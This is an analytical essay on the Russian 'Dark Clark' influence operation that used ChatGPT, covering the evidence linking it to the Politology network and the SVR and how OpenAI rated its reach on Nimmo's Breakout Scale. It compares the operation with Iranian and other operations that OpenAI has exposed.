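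The date of the claim could provide some evidence. Journalists published the Argentine part of the leak in April 2026, and before then an outsider would have had little reason to think that Russians had planted the collar story. If the operators claimed it in 2025, they either had inside knowledge or happened to pick a story that later turned out to be Russian, but by the summer of 2026 they could have read about it in the news. OpenAI presumably has the date, but the press accounts do not include it.

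The questions about Politology are just as ambiguous. After the February investigation, an employee, a rival contractor or somebody the network had offered a job would all have had good reason to ask what journalists had found out. An operator looking for other people's successes to claim might also have asked, learned about the collars and the graffiti from the answer, and put both in the next report. In that case, the questions and the claims of credit would be a single piece of evidence, which would suggest that the operators were outsiders.

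Borrowing from Politology would have been risky if the superior worked there, because a manager in the network would probably have recognised a story that it had paid to publish two years earlier. The operators could more easily have fooled a client or an official elsewhere. The claims are therefore more likely to be true if the superior belonged to Politology, and evidence that they were false would make it more likely that he worked somewhere else.

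The choice of countries is some evidence that Politology ran the operation. Dark Clark's attempts to influence domestic politics concentrated on Argentina and Bolivia, the two countries where the journalists documented Politology's work in 2024. Any Russian group interested in the region might choose Argentina, but Bolivia is a less obvious target.

India is another possible connection. According to INPACT/AEOW, the newer documents show that Politology has begun to target India. The SRC also wrote about India's relations with Latin America. Layan and colleagues report that Ilya Savelyev, an officer of Russia's foreign intelligence service (the SVR) who deals with the network's management, was Russia's consul in Mumbai in 2015. This evidence is suggestive at best, since an operation aimed at Indians would hardly need a platform about small migrant communities on the other side of the world.

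Some of the methods also match. Before Namibia's 2024 election, Politology circulated a forged letter in which Britain appeared to finance the opposition, which drew an official denial. In Angola the network spent $3,400 on graffiti and a demonstration against a visit by President Joe Biden. Peruchon and Layan also found that, in its internal documents, the network praised its own exploits, took credit for other organisations' achievements and passed over failures. Dark Clark's operators behaved very similarly. However, forgery and boasting are common in this trade. The Social Design Agency, the Moscow company that counted hostile press coverage as a success, did both.

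The SRC's researchers apparently did not know that their employers were Russian. In contrast, Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist who wrote for the network for two and a half years, knew that he worked for Russians, though he knew them only by nicknames. Politology's intermediaries in Argentina, however, hid behind supposed local businesspeople, so the network may adjust its cover to the country.

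### Politology's own use of chatbots

INPACT/AEOW's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reproduces the invoices for Politology's chatbot subscriptions, which date from April and May 2026 and were for a little over €20 a month each. The billing address was an apartment building popular with tourists on Madrid's Gran Vía. The email addresses on the invoices led the investigators to Artur Tevosyan, Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. One ChatGPT invoice was in the name of David Denis, who had recently been posted to the French embassy there. Media tied to Politology had attacked him.

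After the investigators shared these details, OpenAI connected the subscriptions to a group of accounts and suspended those accounts. Their users had mostly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic and done open-source research. This differs from Dark Clark's known work, and INPACT/AEOW established no link between the two.

By July, OpenAI had a set of accounts that it could compare with Dark Clark's. A shared payment card or device would have been strong evidence that the organisations were the same, but in October OpenAI still could not say that they were. This counts only slightly against the Politology theory, because offices on different continents may buy their own subscriptions, and Politology planned in the spring to isolate its Central African project from the rest of its work.

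According to *Breached*, the same plans required staff to remove names and other sensitive details from anything they typed into a chatbot. The plans allowed temporary sessions for sensitive questions if staff deleted them straight afterwards, and called for a move towards models on the network's own hardware. Dark Clark's operators instead gave ChatGPT detailed reports on covert work, including one on the Peruvian forgery that they cannot have finished before July. If they belonged to Politology, they were ignoring instructions only a few months old. But office workers often ignore such rules, and managers seldom write them unless staff have already been careless, so the conflict is only weak evidence that the operators worked elsewhere.

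OpenAI has named organisations when it thought the evidence was good enough. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) linked four groups of accounts to people acting on behalf of a known Russian operation. In February 2026, OpenAI tied other accounts to the pro-Russian Rybar network. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that Rybar's branded accounts had published some of the material. Dark Clark had no comparable public channel under Politology's name.

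OpenAI was similarly careful about two Chinese operations that had both circulated pictures of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., apparently taking drugs. It said the overlap was "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

### Whether a state agency gave the orders

The SVR reportedly began taking over Politology in December 2023, about four months after Prigozhin's death. Layan and colleagues saw a document prepared for a meeting between the SVR and Sergey Mashkevich, who runs Politology's projects abroad. In it, a person affiliated with the SVR asked how the network would spend transferred money in a way that looked normal to Russian regulators, and which bank would receive the money. The network answered that it needed a contact from "the Service" to help open the account.

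On 20 December two Russian companies, Intertechtrade LLC and JSC Inter, signed a contract. The journalists concluded that the SVR would send money to Intertechtrade, which would pass it on to Inter in amounts small enough to avoid the tax authorities' attention. They found almost no trace of Intertechtrade's supposed director and think he is fictitious. They also identified Dmitry Faddeev, a former first deputy to the SVR's director, as the man who now sets many of Politology's priorities. Russia has given several of its agents state honours, including one who had served in both Bolivia and Argentina.

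The case that the SVR was involved is strong, but the financial evidence has gaps. The journalists inferred the purpose of the contract, and Peruchon and Layan acknowledge that the use of cash makes a financial link hard to establish. The questions and answers about banks were not in the original leak. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Leaked documents allege Argentine outlets paid to push pro-Russia content* points out that Forbidden Stories did not specify the format or origin of its additional documents.

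The partners' accounts also differ on how much control the SVR had over Politology. INPACT/AEOW's *Anatomy of deception* (2026) says that Politology began to work "in concert with" the SVR, while the same group wrote in October that the service had fully taken it over. These accounts could both be true if Politology first cooperated with the SVR and later came under its control.

Even if the SVR fully controlled Politology, that would connect the SVR with Dark Clark only if Politology ran Dark Clark. If there is a 60 per cent chance that Politology ran it, and a 90 per cent chance that the SVR directed the work if so, then the chance that the SVR directed Dark Clark through Politology is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, but a reader who is quite sure that the SVR controlled Politology should still be much less sure about the SVR's role in Dark Clark.

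The Russian state could also have been responsible without involving Politology. In 2024 the US Justice Department said that the Social Design Agency had worked under the direction of Russia's presidential administration, which is not an intelligence service. A similar contractor could have run Dark Clark for officials with no connection to the SVR. The internal reports show that the operators had a superior, but this would also be true of employees at a private company.

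Russian responses do little to establish who ran the operation. Neither the SVR nor the people named in the February investigation answered the journalists' questions. The Russian embassy in Buenos Aires rejected the April revelations as anti-Russian, but Antoniuk, Lautman and Bot Mutiny quote no Russian response to OpenAI's report on Dark Clark. A denial would have been weak evidence anyway, since Prigozhin denied for years that he was behind the Internet Research Agency, then announced in February 2023 that he had founded it.

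Like BlackSeaNews, the summary of Dubrovsky's article leaves out OpenAI's uncertainty. It says that Russian secret services created a fictional spy and used ChatGPT to set Ukraine and Latin America against each other. The summary may be right about the secret services, but the supposed spy, Mia Clark, was an invented employer who hired researchers, and no published account shows her spying. Lautman was more careful. Her headline has "possible" before the links to Prigozhin's network and "reportedly" before the SVR's control of it.

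### Evidence that could settle it

Politology's accounts are the most promising place to look. Its staff kept receipts for taxis and carnations, so they would probably have recorded the salaries of several researchers in Latin America. The latest document in the first leak dates from November 2024, which may be too early to mention the SRC, but INPACT/AEOW now have hundreds of newer ones. An entry for the SRC or Mia Clark, or a copy of one of the reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT, would come close to proving that Politology ran the operation. Finding none of these would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since a leak rarely contains everything.

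OpenAI could help without publishing private conversations. It could give the dates on which the operators claimed the collar story and the graffiti, and say whether any Dark Clark account shared a device, phone number or means of payment with Tevosyan's group. It could also describe the questions about Politology in more detail. "What has the press published about our St Petersburg office?" would be stronger evidence of a link to Politology than "What is Politology?"

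The SRC's payments to its researchers could also help show who ran the operation. If a payment came from a company that also paid Politology's agents, it would be good evidence of a link between the SRC and Politology, and it would not depend on the operators' honesty or on OpenAI's records.

Proving that a state agency gave the orders would require evidence from higher in the chain of command, such as an official's instruction, a record of state money or testimony from someone who received the orders. Governments sometimes publish such material. When American prosecutors charged 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency in 2018, they quoted an email in which an employee told a relative that the FBI had caught them.

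Future leaks may be less useful. After the breach, Politology planned to split its departments by task and restrict the flow of information between them. If it has done so, files that an employee steals from one unit may no longer show what the others were doing.

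## How far the operation reached, and how OpenAI measured it

OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale because a politician reacted publicly to one of Dark Clark's stories. The rating did not depend on how many people read or believed the story. Ben Nimmo, now an OpenAI investigator, devised the scale in 2020.

### The six categories

*The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo's paper for the Brookings Institution, compares influence operations by how far their material travels. Researchers who expose an operation seldom have reliable information about what it was trying to achieve, and even the people who run such operations find their own results hard to measure. Evidence of how far the material has travelled can be observed and verified by others, and it exists from the moment somebody posts the material, so an investigator can rate an operation on the day they find it, without waiting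 for a survey or an election.

The lower categories depend on how many platforms and communities the material reaches, and the upper ones on who picks it up:

- **Category 1:** The material stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category 2:** It spreads either through one community on several platforms or through several communities on one platform.
- **Category 3:** It reaches several communities on several platforms.
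- **Category 4:** It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
- **Category 5:** High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
- **Category 6:** It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Except for the call for violence, nothing in the scale depends on what the material says or whether it is true. This makes sense for influence operations, which often spread opinions. Nimmo said at an OpenAI event that most of what Russian troll farms posted long before AI was neither false claims nor hate speech.

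OpenAI words the lower categories a little differently from Nimmo's summary, which refers to communities and does not mention authenticity. In its August report on the International Burke Institute, OpenAI put the institute at the lower end of Category 3, which it described as activity on several platforms with some signs of "breakout to authentic audiences". OpenAI's change is sensible, because a fake account can post in ten communities without anybody noticing, but it requires OpenAI to judge which accounts belong to real people.

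### Why Dark Clark reached Category 5

The story about Stepan Bandera began with an email to schools, so the first three categories hardly apply. It reached Category 4 when newspapers in Lima wrote about the school event. The Polish magazine that took up the story is weaker evidence for Category 4, because few Poles would call it mainstream.

The story reached Category 5 when a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's admirers. Nimmo gives political candidates as an example of high-profile people, and a sitting member of a parliament is at least as prominent as a candidate. NPR reports that OpenAI called this the widest-reaching operation it had come across, because a political figure had responded publicly.

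The rating therefore describes Dark Clark's most successful story. OpenAI gave the two halves of the Iranian operation separate ratings, but the press accounts mention only one rating for everything the Russian operators did. If OpenAI had rated the Social Research Center (SRC) separately, it would probably have put the center in Category 1 or 2, because nobody has reported a newspaper or politician citing its work.

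The rating also depends on the operators having caused the school event. OpenAI confirmed the articles and the politician's response, as Lautman writes, but not who started the story. The operators often claimed other people's work as their own. Zazoom's *Dark Clark fronti fittizi e firme inesistenti* (2026), which reproduces the opening of an article in the Italian magazine Formiche, gives two examples. The operators took credit for arguments about the Malvinas (the Falkland Islands) that Argentina has made for decades, and for Brazilian news reports that had only cited a prisoner's video.

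Argentina's constitution makes recovering the Malvinas a national goal, so an investigator who believed the operators' claim about the islands could have put Dark Clark in Category 6. OpenAI put it in Category 5. OpenAI had better reason to believe the claim about the schools, where a forged letter did turn up. But if the operators also falsely claimed credit for that letter, there is no other publicly known reason for the Category 5 rating.

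### Whether anything came near Category 6

Read literally, Nimmo's definition of Category 6 might already cover any school that hung portraits or held an oath because of a forged letter, since that is concrete action. In a similar case in May 2016, the Internet Research Agency used two Facebook pages to call opposing groups of Texans to the same Islamic centre in Houston, and both groups came.

In Houston, people acted on messages the operators had already published, whereas the schools in Lima acted on a direct instruction, and their event then became the material for the message. The head teachers were closer to unwitting helpers than to an audience persuaded by propaganda. OpenAI must have read the definition in a similar way, since it rated the operation no higher than Category 5.

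The Peruvian ministry's warning and the Ecuadorian minister's condemnation, both reported by BlackSeaNews, are a weaker argument for Category 6, because neither was a change of policy. If a warning were enough, every forgery that a government exposed would get the highest rating, even if the operation failed. Nimmo's summary does not require the response to be one the operators wanted, so a ministry that changed how it sends orders to schools because of the fraud would be harder to classify. Neither ministry is known to have done that.

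The suggested entry ban came closest to Category 6, which would have been the obvious rating if Poland had adopted the ban because of the story from Lima. The Bolivian bank rumours, if the operators really started them, could also have qualified had depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

### What the scale leaves out

Brookings presented the scale as a way to gauge an operation's impact without measuring whether it changed its targets' behaviour. This makes the scale quick to use, but an operation can reach a high category with almost no effect. A politician with a few hundred followers can raise a story to Category 5. A rumour that millions of people see on several platforms stays in Category 3 if no journalist or celebrity repeats it, even if many of them believe it.

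Nimmo looked beyond views and likes. In *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, a lesson from a FutureLearn online course, he discusses the problems with engagement figures and suggests asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. Follower counts can also mislead. In one of OpenAI's earlier cases, an X account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers, but somebody had created it in 2014 under another name, used it for three days and left it silent until mid-2024. OpenAI thought the operators had probably taken over a stranger's account, in which case its followers had never chosen to follow them.

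There are hardly any figures on Dark Clark's reach. The press accounts give no readership figures for any SRC article, and no view or share counts for the story about President Milei's dogs, the Brazilian influencer or the school event. In August, by contrast, OpenAI reported that the Telegram channels in the Burke Institute case generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and that typical social media posts drew few views.

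The best available clues to the operation's reach are the fact-checks and official denials that Antoniuk mentions. Fact-checkers usually choose claims that are already circulating, so somebody must have been sharing the ones they examined. But a few messages from worried readers may be enough to prompt a fact-check, and a ministry may deny a forgery because it bears the ministry's name, even if few people have seen it.

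Nimmo's scale is least useful for the SRC. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the scale's categories work well for operations that try to go viral but poorly for those that do not need a wide audience. It quotes Anthropic, which called in 2025 for more ways to evaluate operations that build relationships and join communities. The paper proposes a framework that also covers this kind of integration, conversations between individuals and AI systems, and information inside the AI models themselves.

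If the operators set up the SRC to meet professors and former diplomats, one useful introduction could have mattered more to them than 10,000 readers, but the center would still have scored near the bottom of the scale. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in the Focus Lens News case, where it rated only the public-facing part, at the low end of Category 2, and said it had too little evidence to assess the social engineering (tricking people into giving information or help) and other covert work.

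Some of the confusion comes from terminology. EU DisinfoLab, a research group that has compared several ways of measuring disinformation, notes that their terms for impact vary and include "effect" and "effectiveness". The Breakout Scale measures something narrower than either word suggests. "Reach" is closer, though it may still suggest audience numbers.

### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation published far more articles than Dark Clark is known to have published, but it received a lower rating. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors, which they sent under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that the articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, the first in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. The total of almost 100, or six or seven a month, includes republished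 pieces, so the number of different texts was smaller.

Some outlets were easier to get into than others. NPR found one of the personas in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anybody can sign up and post without staff review. The London-based Middle East Monitor is a better example of a successful placement. NPR cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles there by four of the false authors. The outlet has since taken down their author pages, while the posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR published its story.

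Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but most followers of a news page never see a given article, and OpenAI does not appear to have published readership figures. The Iranian articles may still have had more readers in total than the story about the school in Lima. If a well-known politician had reacted to even one of them, the articles could have moved up to Category 5, but OpenAI evidently found no such reaction.

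The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian. These drew few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI put them in Category 2. They are a useful comparison with the articles because the operators, the AI model and much of the subject matter were the same. The articles reached the audiences of existing publications, while the comments came from accounts that few people had any reason to follow. But the operators may also have put much more care into the articles, and a higher category on this scale doesn't mean that more people read the content to the end or were persuaded by it.

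### The comparison of 30 operations

OpenAI found the same pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed since early 2024. Those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. NPR describes the same result from a narrower comparison, among the campaigns mentioned by the accounts in the October report.

The finding is plausible, but part of it may come from the scale itself. An operation that places an article in a mainstream outlet enters Category 4 by definition, while one that uses only fake accounts gets there only if a journalist or someone famous notices it. If OpenAI measured reach by these categories, it was bound to find that operations with media placements did better. Readership figures would avoid this circularity, but the press accounts of the comparison neither include any nor break down the 30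 cases.

The operations also differed in other ways. A group that can write a convincing article and negotiate with an editor probably has more money, patience or experience than one that posts batches of comments, and it might do better on social media too if it tried. The Iranian operation allows a fairer comparison because the same group tried both methods, but it is only one case.

All 30 operations had used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had caught them. The sample therefore leaves out groups that run AI models on their own computers, use no AI, or have hidden their purpose well. It is hard to know which way this skews the result. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for 50 comments in different voices is easy to notice, so the sample may include too many clumsy operations with fake accounts. But investigators can also find a published article easily, while a successful conversation in a private group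 may leave no public trace. The comparison is fair evidence about the operations OpenAI has found, but much weaker evidence about influence operations in general.

### The "most complex" operation

The headline of a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026), used another superlative, "most complex", and attributed it to OpenAI. The report also called the operation an "attempt", which most readers would not associate with a record rating for reach. Antoniuk, Lautman, NPR and Bot Mutiny do not repeat the phrase "most complex".

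The comparison was presumably with OpenAI's own cases, since its October report opened by reviewing two and a half years of them. Nobody has published a scale for complexity like Nimmo's scale for reach, so the claim is a judgement. Dark Clark did have many parts, including a research staff, forged letters and fake leaks.

It is unclear whether OpenAI meant the most complex of all its cases or only of its false fronts. Dark Clark is a strong candidate among the false fronts, because the Burke Institute's research was mostly copied and the Iranian group only had to invent journalists. The Chinese operation that OpenAI described in February 2026 was much larger, so Dark Clark could be the most complex of all the cases only if variety of methods counts for more than size.

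An operation's complexity is a poor guide to its effect. In August OpenAI wrote that it had never before disrupted a Russian operation as elaborate as the Burke Institute's, but in the same report it described the immediate impact as limited. The SRC was the most elaborate part of Dark Clark, with a payroll and dozens of articles, yet it has no known effect on public debate. The Category 5 rating came instead from an email asking for a short school event.

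Outside commentators have not treated Dark Clark as a great success for Russia. Lautman discusses the rating alongside the operators' exaggerations. The article that Zazoom reproduces goes further and describes the operation as aimed first at the people paying for it and second at the Latin American public. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that Russians are "constantly engaging in these sorts of active measures", which makes Dark Clark sound routine.

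### OpenAI as judge of its own cases

OpenAI chose the case, gathered the evidence and assigned the rating, using a scale that its principal investigator had invented. A high rating makes the investigators' work look important, but it also means OpenAI publicly acknowledges that people who used ChatGPT ran an unusually far-reaching operation. OpenAI has often given low ratings, as it did to the Burke Institute and Focus Lens News, so it does not seem to inflate them routinely.

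Nimmo also designed the scale well before he joined OpenAI, so he cannot have shaped it to suit the company's cases. He did have some ties to the technology industry at the time. His paper discloses that Facebook had given him access to data for his broader research, and that Google, Facebook and Twitter gave Brookings general support. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, wants other measures in addition to the Breakout Scale.

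The best answer to the objection is that the categories rest on public events. Anyone who doubts the Category 5 rating can check the articles from Lima and Warsaw and the politician's statement against Nimmo's definitions. A critic who thinks one member of the European Parliament is too minor to justify that rating can use the same evidence to argue for Category 4.

This answer works for the story's reach but not for the operators' role in it, which outsiders cannot check from public events. If one of the schools released its copy of the email, investigators could look at where it came from and when it was sent, and compare it with what the operators told their superior.
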